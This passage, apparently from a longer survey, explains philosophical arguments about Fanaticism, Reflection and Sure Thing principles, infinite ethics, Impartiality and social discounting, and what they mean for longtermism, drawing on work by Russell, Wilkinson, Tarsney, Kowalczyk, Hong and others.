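The middle step relies on a theorem by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. Suppose the safe option adds 1,000 lives and the gamble has a one-in-a-million chance of adding some vast number. For any total the world might reach, the safe option makes the difference only if the background falls short by 1,000 lives or less. The gamble can make up a far larger shortfall, but only one time in a million. If the uncertainty about the background is wide enough, the background is so unlikely to fall within any particular band of 1,000 lives that the gamble gives the better chance of reaching any given total.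 A spread on the scale of a billion lives is enough here, provided it includes very bad possibilities as well as very good ones.

Wilkinson finds it absurd to need years of digging before reaching a conclusion you already know you will reach. Russell identifies the principle behind this as Negative Reflection, the principle that if one prospect is not better than another given any possible answer to some question, it is not better now.

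### What Reflection rules out

Negative Reflection and Stochastic Dominance together imply that Fanaticism is false, which Russell calls the big problem. The proof closely resembles Lin's ticket swap, because Fanaticism implies that some gambles, like her ticket, are better than anything they could pay. If two such gambles are alike except that one has slightly better prizes, that one is better by Stochastic Dominance. But whatever it turns out to pay is worse than the other gamble, so by Negative Reflection it is not better before we learn what it pays.

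Wilkinson's premises imply that Fanaticism is true, and two of them imply that it is false. They cannot all be correct.

The smaller problem concerns options that are hard to compare. Suppose a wilderness hike and a moving one-person show are neither better than each other nor equally good, and that adding a free sticker to one of them would not settle the matter. Consider these prospects:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
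|---|---|---|
| Plain | Hike | Show |
| Sweetened | Hike + sticker | Show |
| Plain, reversed | Show | Hike |

The sweetened prospect is better than the reversed one by Stochastic Dominance, since the plain prospect and its reverse have the same probabilities. But it isn't better given either heads or tails. Negative Reflection therefore rules out incomparable options like these. Russell prefers to reject incomparability, but he doesn't want to assume such a controversial view here. He adds that fanatics have special reasons to expect incomparable prospects, because nobody can write down a rule that extends expected value to every gamble with unlimited prizes and still satisfies the usual axioms.

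Defenders of incomparability can switch to Positive Reflection, which replaces "not better" with "at least as good". This principle allows incomparable options, but combined with Stochastic Dominance it still rules out Fanaticism.

### The finite version, and a choice between two fanaticisms

Reflection covers questions with infinitely many answers. Russell asks whether a more modest principle could serve the same purpose and settles on a finite Sure Thing Principle, close to Savage's. It says that if two prospects are equally good unless some event happens, the better one overall is the one that is better if the event does happen. This principle is consistent with Fanaticism and with incomparability. It cannot support the Indology argument in its current form, because the uncertain background in that argument has infinitely many possible values, but Russell finds a new argument that the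 principle can support.

Russell starts with a theory that seems to satisfy Background Independence without implying Positive Fanaticism. It gives n happy lives a utility of −1/2ⁿ, so zero, one and two lives have utilities of −1, −½ and −¼. One life for sure is better than a coin flip between none and two, which has an expected utility of −0.625. Each extra life in the background halves every utility, which doesn't change the ranking, so Background Independence holds. Utility never rises above zero, so Positive Fanaticism is false.

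If lives of suffering count as negative numbers, ten of them have a utility of −1,024 and thirty have a utility of about −1.07 billion. A one-in-a-million risk of thirty miserable lives is therefore worse than ten for certain. So the curve that avoids Positive Fanaticism leads to Negative Fanaticism. A curve that bent upwards would avoid Negative Fanaticism but lead to Positive Fanaticism, and a straight line would lead to both.

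Russell proves, without assuming expected utility, that at least one form of Fanaticism follows from the finite Sure Thing Principle, Background Independence, Compensation for both gains and losses, the principle that prospects with the same outcome probabilities are equally good, and what he calls Simple Comparability. Simple Comparability is the assumption that a coin flip between a good outcome and a bad one is good, bad or neutral.

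### Russell's verdict

Russell ends with a list of the positions still available to someone who keeps Stochastic Dominance:

| Position | Main cost | Fanaticism |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Reflection, with a limit on the value of each place | Gives up Compensation | False |
| Keep Reflection, with one limit on total utility | Known distant facts can change what is best here | False |
| Keep only the finite Sure Thing Principle | Rejects Reflection although very similar arguments support it | True in at least one form, unless another premise goes |
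| Reject the Sure Thing Principle too | Information can be harmful even in simple cases | Open |
| Rank prospects only by Stochastic Dominance | Most risky options are incomparable | Gamble neither better nor worse |

His closing discussion counts somewhat against Fanaticism. Total utilitarianism combined with expected value owed much of its appeal to clean general principles such as Separability. Once there are infinitely many possibilities, it can keep those principles only in restricted forms, while theories that reject Fanaticism can keep some of them in full.

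Russell concludes only that neither argument is persuasive, and he leaves open whether Fanaticism is true. At the end he calls it "premature to be confident in any of" the surviving views. He included the verdict on the two arguments in the abstract of his October 2021 working paper. In the published abstract, he leaves it out and emphasises how unstable the situation is.

### Wilkinson's reply

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts that we must give up full Separability. He also rejects Simple Separability, because it would still allow a decision today to depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St. Petersburg game. His replacement applies only when the background is statistically independent of the options. This removes the contradiction in the bonus-coin proof, where the backgrounds are not independent. The replacement still applies to the Indus Valley background,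 which is independent, so Tarsney's theorem now implies Fanaticism without any appeal to Reflection.

Wilkinson answers the charge that this restriction is arbitrary by proposing a narrower version of the Sure Thing Principle. Whatever you learn about the Indus Valley, you face the same two options, each shifted by the same amount. In Lin's case, each answer leaves her comparing her ticket with a different sum, such as $2 or $4. Wilkinson thinks that reaching the same verdict on one repeated comparison justifies a firm conclusion in advance, even if reaching it on a series of different comparisons doesn't.

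This is a real difference, and it answers the complaint that any reason for the weaker principle must also support the stronger one. But it will not persuade everyone who rejects Fanaticism. People who put one ceiling on total utility think that a shift matters, because extra lives count for less near the ceiling. The two-galaxy view satisfies Wilkinson's new principle but avoids Fanaticism. Wilkinson excludes that view by assuming that it does not matter which people have which levels of well-being.

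The new principle also has a serious drawback, which Wilkinson acknowledges. Combined with Stochastic Dominance, it yields almost every verdict of expected value theory, so it leaves hardly any room for caution about risk. The principle also covers fewer cases than the Egyptian example suggests. It does not apply, for example, if we are unsure how often civilisations destroy themselves, because our own prospects are then correlated with those of distant civilisations.

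### A rescue at sea

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, uses a rescue case instead of distant galaxies. A rescue boat can either reach an island with one person for certain, or try for an island with four people and succeed one time in three. Suppose nobody knows which of the five people is on which island, and every arrangement is equally likely. Heading for the one-person island gives each person a 3/15 chance of survival, and heading for the four-person island gives each a 4/15 chance. Heading for the four-person island is better for everyone, so it seems better overall. It shouldn't matter who is saved, so that choice is still better when the captain knows where everyone is.

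The same reasoning favours the large island whenever its population multiplied by the chance of reaching it exceeds the small island's population, which amounts to Fanaticism about rescues. The argument counts against bounded utility even in finite cases, because a captain with bounded utility will sometimes choose the small island although everyone would have a better chance of survival if the boat went to the large one.

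Kowalczyk finds that these premises also conflict when there are infinitely many people. He describes two ways of helping an endless row of people. Both have the same probabilities of saving one person, two people, four people and so on, which suggests that they are equally good. But one gives every person in the row a better chance of being saved.

He responds to Russell that "better" may have no single correct meaning in such cases. He compares this with Galileo's puzzle about whether there are as many square numbers as whole numbers. Pairing each number with its square suggests that there are, but the squares are only some of the whole numbers. If both ways of extending "as many" to infinite collections are acceptable, we don't have to choose between them, and they still give the same answers for finite ones. Likewise, every acceptable way of extending "better" might agree on Fanaticism.

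The analogy is weakest at that last point, because nobody proposes to solve Galileo's puzzle by changing how we count finite collections, whereas defenders of bounded utility propose to change the verdicts in finite cases. Kowalczyk needs a reason to exclude their view from the acceptable meanings of "better", and he says he has not fully defended the account.

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that, with minimal further assumptions, Fanaticism implies that any chance of infinite value is better than a guarantee of any finite value. Since nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is impossible, fanatics should in practice spend all their effort pursuing it.

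### Trouble for anti-fanatics

Opponents of Fanaticism also have a consistency problem. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) points out that real choices are rarely between a certainty and a long shot. Voting or working to reduce existential risk slightly changes the odds of a result that was already possible. A thorough anti-fanatic should therefore prefer a sure improvement to any small enough shift in probability, whatever the initial odds.

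That preference leads to a cycle. Suppose there are three equally likely states and, for illustration, that one chance in three counts as small. Higher numbers represent better outcomes.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each trade replaces a very good outcome with a poor one in one state and adds a sure improvement in every state. The anti-fanatic accepts all three trades and ends up certain to get something worse than they started with. If the probabilities are smaller, the cycle takes more trades.

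Bounded utility avoids the circle, so it can't be anti-fanatical in this thorough sense. Using n ÷ (n + 1,000) again, suppose that the world will contain 1,000 lives if humanity dies out soon and a million if it doesn't, and that the chance of extinction is one in 10,000. Saving one extra life for sure raises expected utility by about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten million raises it by about 5 × 10⁻⁸, even though that saves only a tenth of a life in expectation. Bounded utility favours the long shot here, unlike plain expected value, because an extra life would probably be added to a world where utility is already close to its upper bound, and so would add almost nothing.

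Tarsney recommends a middle position in which people may have no preference between the gamble and the sure thing. They can then decline many long shots, as long as they treat their past choices as commitments. Someone who had made the first two trades in the table would have to refuse the third. Tarsney's only argument for preferring this position to Fanaticism is that Fanaticism is counterintuitive, and the position gives no guidance on whether to make the first trade.

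## Infinite populations, impartiality and longtermism, 2022 to 2024

The arguments about distant galaxies depend on the assumption that a happy life counts the same wherever someone lives it. In the Parfit lecture, Russell questions this assumption, which he calls Impartiality: the same benefit to two equally well-off people counts equally for overall good, wherever and whenever they live. This is a claim about which outcomes are better, so it doesn't forbid parents to give scarce medicine to their own child first. Russell isn't confident that Impartiality is false, but he thinks philosophers underrate the case against it, and much of the argument for longtermism depends on Impartiality.

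Russell says that infinite ethics might be a pointless distraction or the most important thing in the world, and that not knowing which is reason enough to check. His cases involve futures with no fixed end. For example, people might have an infinite afterlife, or our descendants might tunnel through black holes into new universes and keep doing so forever. The problems of infinite ethics arise as long as any such story has a positive probability. Some also arise if the future is sure to end but nobody knows when.

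Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, warned that theories that add up value risk paralysis in an infinite world, because a finite good deed makes no difference to an infinite total. Russell sets such technical problems aside and looks for ethical ones.

### The hypermatter cases

Suppose a disaster has left hazardous "hypermatter" near two planets, Alderaan and Bespin. At some unknown time it will decay and cause widespread suffering, and the longer it takes, the more generations will suffer. Burying it would spare one planet, chosen at random, but would delay and prolong the suffering on the other. All generations are the same size.

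| Probability | Who suffers if it is left alone | Who suffers if it is buried |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | Generation 1, both planets | Generations 2–3, Alderaan |
| 1/6 | Generation 1, both planets | Generations 2–3, Bespin |
| 1/9 | Generations 2–3, both planets | Generations 4–7, Alderaan |
| 1/9 | Generations 2–3, both planets | Generations 4–7, Bespin |
| … | … | … |

In every row, the same number of people suffer under either option. Impartiality implies that the two outcomes are equally bad, so burying the hypermatter is sure to turn out no better. "Surely as Good", the lecture's weaker form of dominance, then implies that burying it is no better an option.

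But each person's own risk looks quite different:

| Generation | Risk if left alone | Risk if buried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2–3 | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| 4–7 | 4/27 | 1/9 |

The first generation escapes entirely, and everyone after that faces a quarter less risk. Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for every individual, implies that burying the hypermatter is better. So these two principles and Impartiality can't all be true.

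Normally, lowering everyone's risk must also lower the number of victims, because the expected number of victims is the sum of everyone's risks. Here the actual number of victims is always finite, but that sum is infinite, as in the St. Petersburg game. Reducing an infinite sum by a quarter leaves it infinite, so everyone's risk can fall without the number of victims falling. Russell thinks the conflict is especially hard for utilitarians because the economist John Harsanyi's influential argument for utilitarianism relies on all three principles.

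In another version, each planet controls only its own store. If Alderaan leaves its store alone, there is a 1/3 chance that one generation there suffers, a 2/9 chance that two do and a 4/27 chance that four do. Burying the store lowers those chances to 0, 1/6 and 1/9, and gives a 1/2 chance that no generation there suffers. By Stochastic Dominance, Alderaan should prefer to bury its store, and so should Bespin. Separability, applied twice, then implies that it is better for both planets to bury their stores than for neither to do so. But if both do, the result is the same as burying the single store in the original case, and just as many people suffer.

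This has the same form as the bonus-coin proof. Russell points out that neither planet affects the other at all, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by harming the other. He also identifies a practical problem with giving up Separability. People who find infinite ethics too hard would have no reason to expect that they could get the right answer by working out what is best within the finite region they can affect and ignoring the rest of the universe.

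### Pascal's Principle

Russell then compares a utopia that is certain to last a trillion trillion years, after which nobody exists, with a gamble. The gamble will almost certainly bring mediocrity and despair for just as long, but it has a one in a trillion trillion chance of a utopia that lasts forever. According to Pascal's Principle, any increase in the probability of an infinite good, however small, is better than any finite gain. The gamble is therefore better under this principle, and would still be better if the sure utopia were a billion times longer and the chance a billion times smaller.

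Russell argues that Impartiality makes this principle very hard to avoid, given a couple of side premises he considers very modest. He omits the technical proof from the talk. One of his objections to the principle is what he calls an incredulous stare, since the gamble will almost certainly make everyone much worse off.

He also objects that nobody could follow it. There are many conceivable routes to an infinite good, including rival religions and new universes, so an agent would have to weigh them against each other. Some philosophers say such comparisons are incoherent. Russell is convinced they are coherent but doesn't think we are in a position to make them. A donor considering malaria nets would need to know how the nets affect the chances of saving immortal souls or of someone eventually creating a new universe. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for having no idea about the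 effects that matter most, and he thinks this kind is especially intractable.

### Hong and Russell's general result

The hypermatter case assumes that only the number of victims matters. *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell 2024) shows that dominance and Pareto conflict under much weaker assumptions. Russell wrote the paper with Frank Hong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and it appeared in *Noûs* in November 2024.

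In their main example, a hotel divides infinitely many guests into a Red Team and a Blue Team. Each team has cohorts of 2 people, 16 people, 512 people and so on, with 2^(n²) people in the nth. The hotel can run either of two games:

- **One Team Wins.** A coin flip picks a team. The hotel then flips another coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n flips, everyone in the nth cohort of the chosen team gets a cake.
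- **Both Teams Can Win.** Nobody gets a cake if the first flip is heads. If the first heads comes on flip n + 1, everyone in the nth cohort of *both* teams gets one.

A guest in the nth cohort has a 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ chance of a cake in either game, so the games are equally good for everyone. But the first game always hands out more cakes:

| Flip on which heads first comes up | One Team Wins | Both Teams Can Win |
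|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 512 | 32 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

Ex Ante Pareto makes the games equally good, and Statewise Dominance makes the first one better. Earlier versions of the paradox, including one by Wilkinson, assumed that value adds up across people and that expected value settles what is good for each of them. Hong and Russell replace these assumptions and prove that four principles are inconsistent:

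- **Statewise Dominance:** a prospect that is sure to turn out better is better.
- **Ex Ante Pareto:** a prospect that is at least as good for every individual is at least as good overall.
- **Interpersonal Compensation:** whatever goods a finite group might receive, there are some goods for some finite group of *other* people that would be better overall.
- **Stochastic Compensation:** if a person would get some good in one event, then for any other event at least as probable, there is a good that would be at least as valuable to them if they got it in that event instead.

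Interpersonal Compensation is weaker than it may look. It allows special concern for equality or for the worst off. It can also require that only equally serious benefits compensate for a loss, so it does not imply, in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's example, that enough television viewers' enjoyment could outweigh an electrician's agony.

Hong and Russell dismiss the option of giving up Statewise Dominance the fastest. They think a theory that ranks a prospect higher when it is certain to turn out worse is no longer about the same subject.

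Giving up Stochastic Compensation means that a larger chance of a benefit can be worse for someone than a smaller chance of the same benefit. A theory might have this result if it excludes states that are too strange, such as very long runs of tails. Suppose the cut-off is just strict enough to exclude the states in which a guest called Namaan wins in Both Teams Can Win. The hotel then changes that game to give him twice his original chance, and a hundred cakes instead of one. Under this theory, One Team Wins is still better for him, because the states in which he would get the hundred cakes are too strange to count.

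Most ways of discounting small probabilities, however, never count a larger chance of a good for less than a smaller one, so they satisfy Stochastic Compensation and do not escape the paradox. Barrington (2022) notes in *Ignoring the Improbable* that discounting solves Pascal's mugging and helps absolutist moral theories give guidance under risk. But rounding small probabilities to zero creates a conflict between Ex Ante Pareto and Statewise Dominance. Suppose that one in a million is small enough to round down, and a million people each hold a ticket in a lottery for one cake. The lottery is then no better than nothing for any of them, so by Ex Ante Pareto it is no better than nothing overall. Yet somebody is certain to get a cake, so by Statewise Dominance it is better than nothing. This argument needs no infinite population, so it also applies to people who think infinite cases are irrelevant.

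Rejecting Interpersonal Compensation leaves two main kinds of view. Social discounting gives some people less weight than others. The pure Paretian view holds that one outcome is better than another only if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. On this view, saving a drowning child does not make the world better if the rescuer gets muddy shoes. Hong and Russell prove that any view that rejects Interpersonal Compensation but treats everyone alike must be close to the Paretian view.

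Giving up Ex Ante Pareto means that a prospect can be better for every individual but worse overall. Some philosophers might accept this because they think what matters is the overall pattern of good and bad experiences, not who has them. Suppose there is one person at every whole-number level of welfare, including negative levels, and everyone moves up by one. Everyone is better off, but the pattern is unchanged. Other views hold that actual gains to people matter but mere reductions in their risk do not. It would then be unclear when reducing everyone's risk of harm is good.

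Another response, which Russell mentions in the lecture, is to deny that there is a single overall ranking. He lists this as one of several "deflationary" options, along with the ideas that infinity is impossible and that moral principles don't apply to infinite cases. Jacob Nebel of Princeton has since reached a conclusion of this kind in *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026), also published in *Noûs*. Nebel argues that if we are rational and want only what is best for each of infinitely many people, we must care about some of them more than others. He concludes that value is fundamentally agent-relative, so what is better can depend on who is asking.

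### Discounting future people

Economists often discount future benefits for undisputed reasons. If future people will be richer, for instance, an extra sandwich will do them less good. Social discounting in Russell's sense, by contrast, gives less weight to the same benefit when it comes later. At 1% a year, a harm to one person today counts for more than the same harm to 23,000 people in a thousand years, or to 500 million people in two thousand.

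Frank Ramsey called discounting future welfare just because it comes later ethically indefensible, Parfit called it outrageous, and John Broome calls it reprehensible. Parfit asks you to imagine learning, just after your 21st birthday, that you will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert.

Russell replies that the view may be outrageous but it does have an ethical defence, which is how well it handles his problems. In the lecture he compares it with two kinds of view that keep Impartiality:

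| View | Dominance | Ex Ante Pareto | Separability | Avoids Pascal's Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social discounting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impartial, without dominance | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Impartial, with dominance | Yes | No | No | No |

The discount rate could also be tiny. At 0.0000001% a year, people two thousand years apart have almost the same weight, so a dessert for Cleopatra would not outweigh a much greater harm to someone today. Russell suggests that the correct rate might also be vague, with many candidates and none of them definitely wrong. Some candidates could give later people more weight than us, in which case neither group would definitely count for less.

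If the discount rate is small enough, some extreme long shots are still worth taking. With a steady population, an endless future discounted at 0.0000001% a year is worth a billion times its first year. The sure utopia of a trillion trillion years captures almost all of that value, so it is better than Russell's gamble. But he also raises the possibility of rates as low as one part in 10^100. An endless utopia would then be worth 10^100 years, and a one in 10^24 chance of it would be worth 10^76 years, far more than the 10^24 years of the sure utopia. Pascal's Principle would still be false, but only because even smaller chances would not be worth taking.

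Discounting by date may also not be enough. Hong and Russell note that physicists take seriously the hypothesis that space is infinite, in which case there are probably infinitely many people. If infinitely many of them are alive at once, the weights must also shrink with distance, or by some other rule. However the weights are assigned, they must add up to a finite total, so they approach zero. Hong and Russell point out that any benefit to one person, however small, would then outweigh giving the best possible lives to everyone in some infinite group. A low discount rate only makes that group more distant. They call this implication "rather scandalous".

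### What this means for longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill treat short-run effects as little more than tiebreakers. If Pascal's Principle is true, all finite effects are little more than tiebreakers, even those that last for millions of years. Longtermists might answer that humanity must survive to create new universes, so reducing extinction risk is still the priority. But survival could also lead to endless suffering, and an infinite afterlife might not depend on humanity's survival. Russell says he can't imagine how we would work out the relevant probabilities, and sees no reason to think that maximising finite value is a reasonable approximation.

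Longtermism could well survive if Impartiality is false and the discount rate is tiny, because people a billion years from now might count for almost as much as we do and there could be many more of them. Russell accepts this, but adds that the argument would then need different foundations. It would also depend on the discount rate, since at 1% a year the far future hardly counts.

The case for reducing existential risk does not always depend on tiny probabilities. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill answer the charge of fanaticism by pointing out that people sensibly wear seat belts and bicycle helmets against risks of about one in a million. They think society has better odds than that of affecting the far future, and suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence.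 They find the matter less clear for individuals. If the effect is proportional, a $10,000 donation to the same work has a one in ten billion chance of averting such a catastrophe.

At a probability of one in 100,000, the spending can be worthwhile even if the future is not vast. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, $1 billion saves 80,000 of them in expectation, or one for every $12,500. That calculation doesn't depend on Fanaticism or on Impartiality towards future people. These principles become important when someone claims that the spending is far better than every alternative, or when the probability is so small that only an enormous future could make up for it.

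In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that if value is impartial and adds up across lives, the future may have no expected value, even if every possible outcome is finite. He imagines civilisation spreading to isolated clusters of planets, which multiply and die out at random, and whose inhabitants might on average be either happy or miserable. Very large totals are then probable enough that the good outcomes contribute an infinite positive amount to the expected value and the bad ones an infinite negative amount, so the sum is undefined. If there is any positive probability that this model is right, the overall expected value is undefined too, and expected value theory can't rank any of our options, whether they involve malaria nets or asteroid defence. Wilkinson thinks a stronger theory of risk can solve this problem without giving up Impartiality, so the result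 counts against relying on expected value alone.

Russell ends the lecture by saying that he doesn't know whether Impartiality is true, whether longtermism is right, or what the best way to do good is. He would like a theory of what counts as a reasonable attempt to do good in such ignorance, but says he has none.

Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, had already explored why one is hard to find. In his example, Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 units of utility or trade it for an even chance of a mug worth 96. She thinks that standard expected utility and a risk-averse theory like Buchak's, which squares probabilities, are equally likely to be correct. An oracle offers to tell her which theory is correct. She would then gamble if it were the standard theory and keep the sticker otherwise.

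| Option | Standard theory | Risk-averse theory | Average | Average, with each theory judging only the cases where it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Both theories rank asking below gambling, and averaging their evaluations puts it last, even though asking seems obviously sensible. The rule in the final column recommends asking because it excludes each theory's evaluations of cases where that theory is false.

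But Russell proves that if risk aversion might be rational, anyone who always values learning the moral or decision-theoretic truth must sometimes avoid learning ordinary facts. In his example, Rico should turn down a gamble now but accept it once he learns how a coin landed, whichever way it landed. So he would do better not to look at the coin. Russell does not know whether to give up the view that ordinary information is always valuable, the same view about moral and decision-theoretic information, or both.
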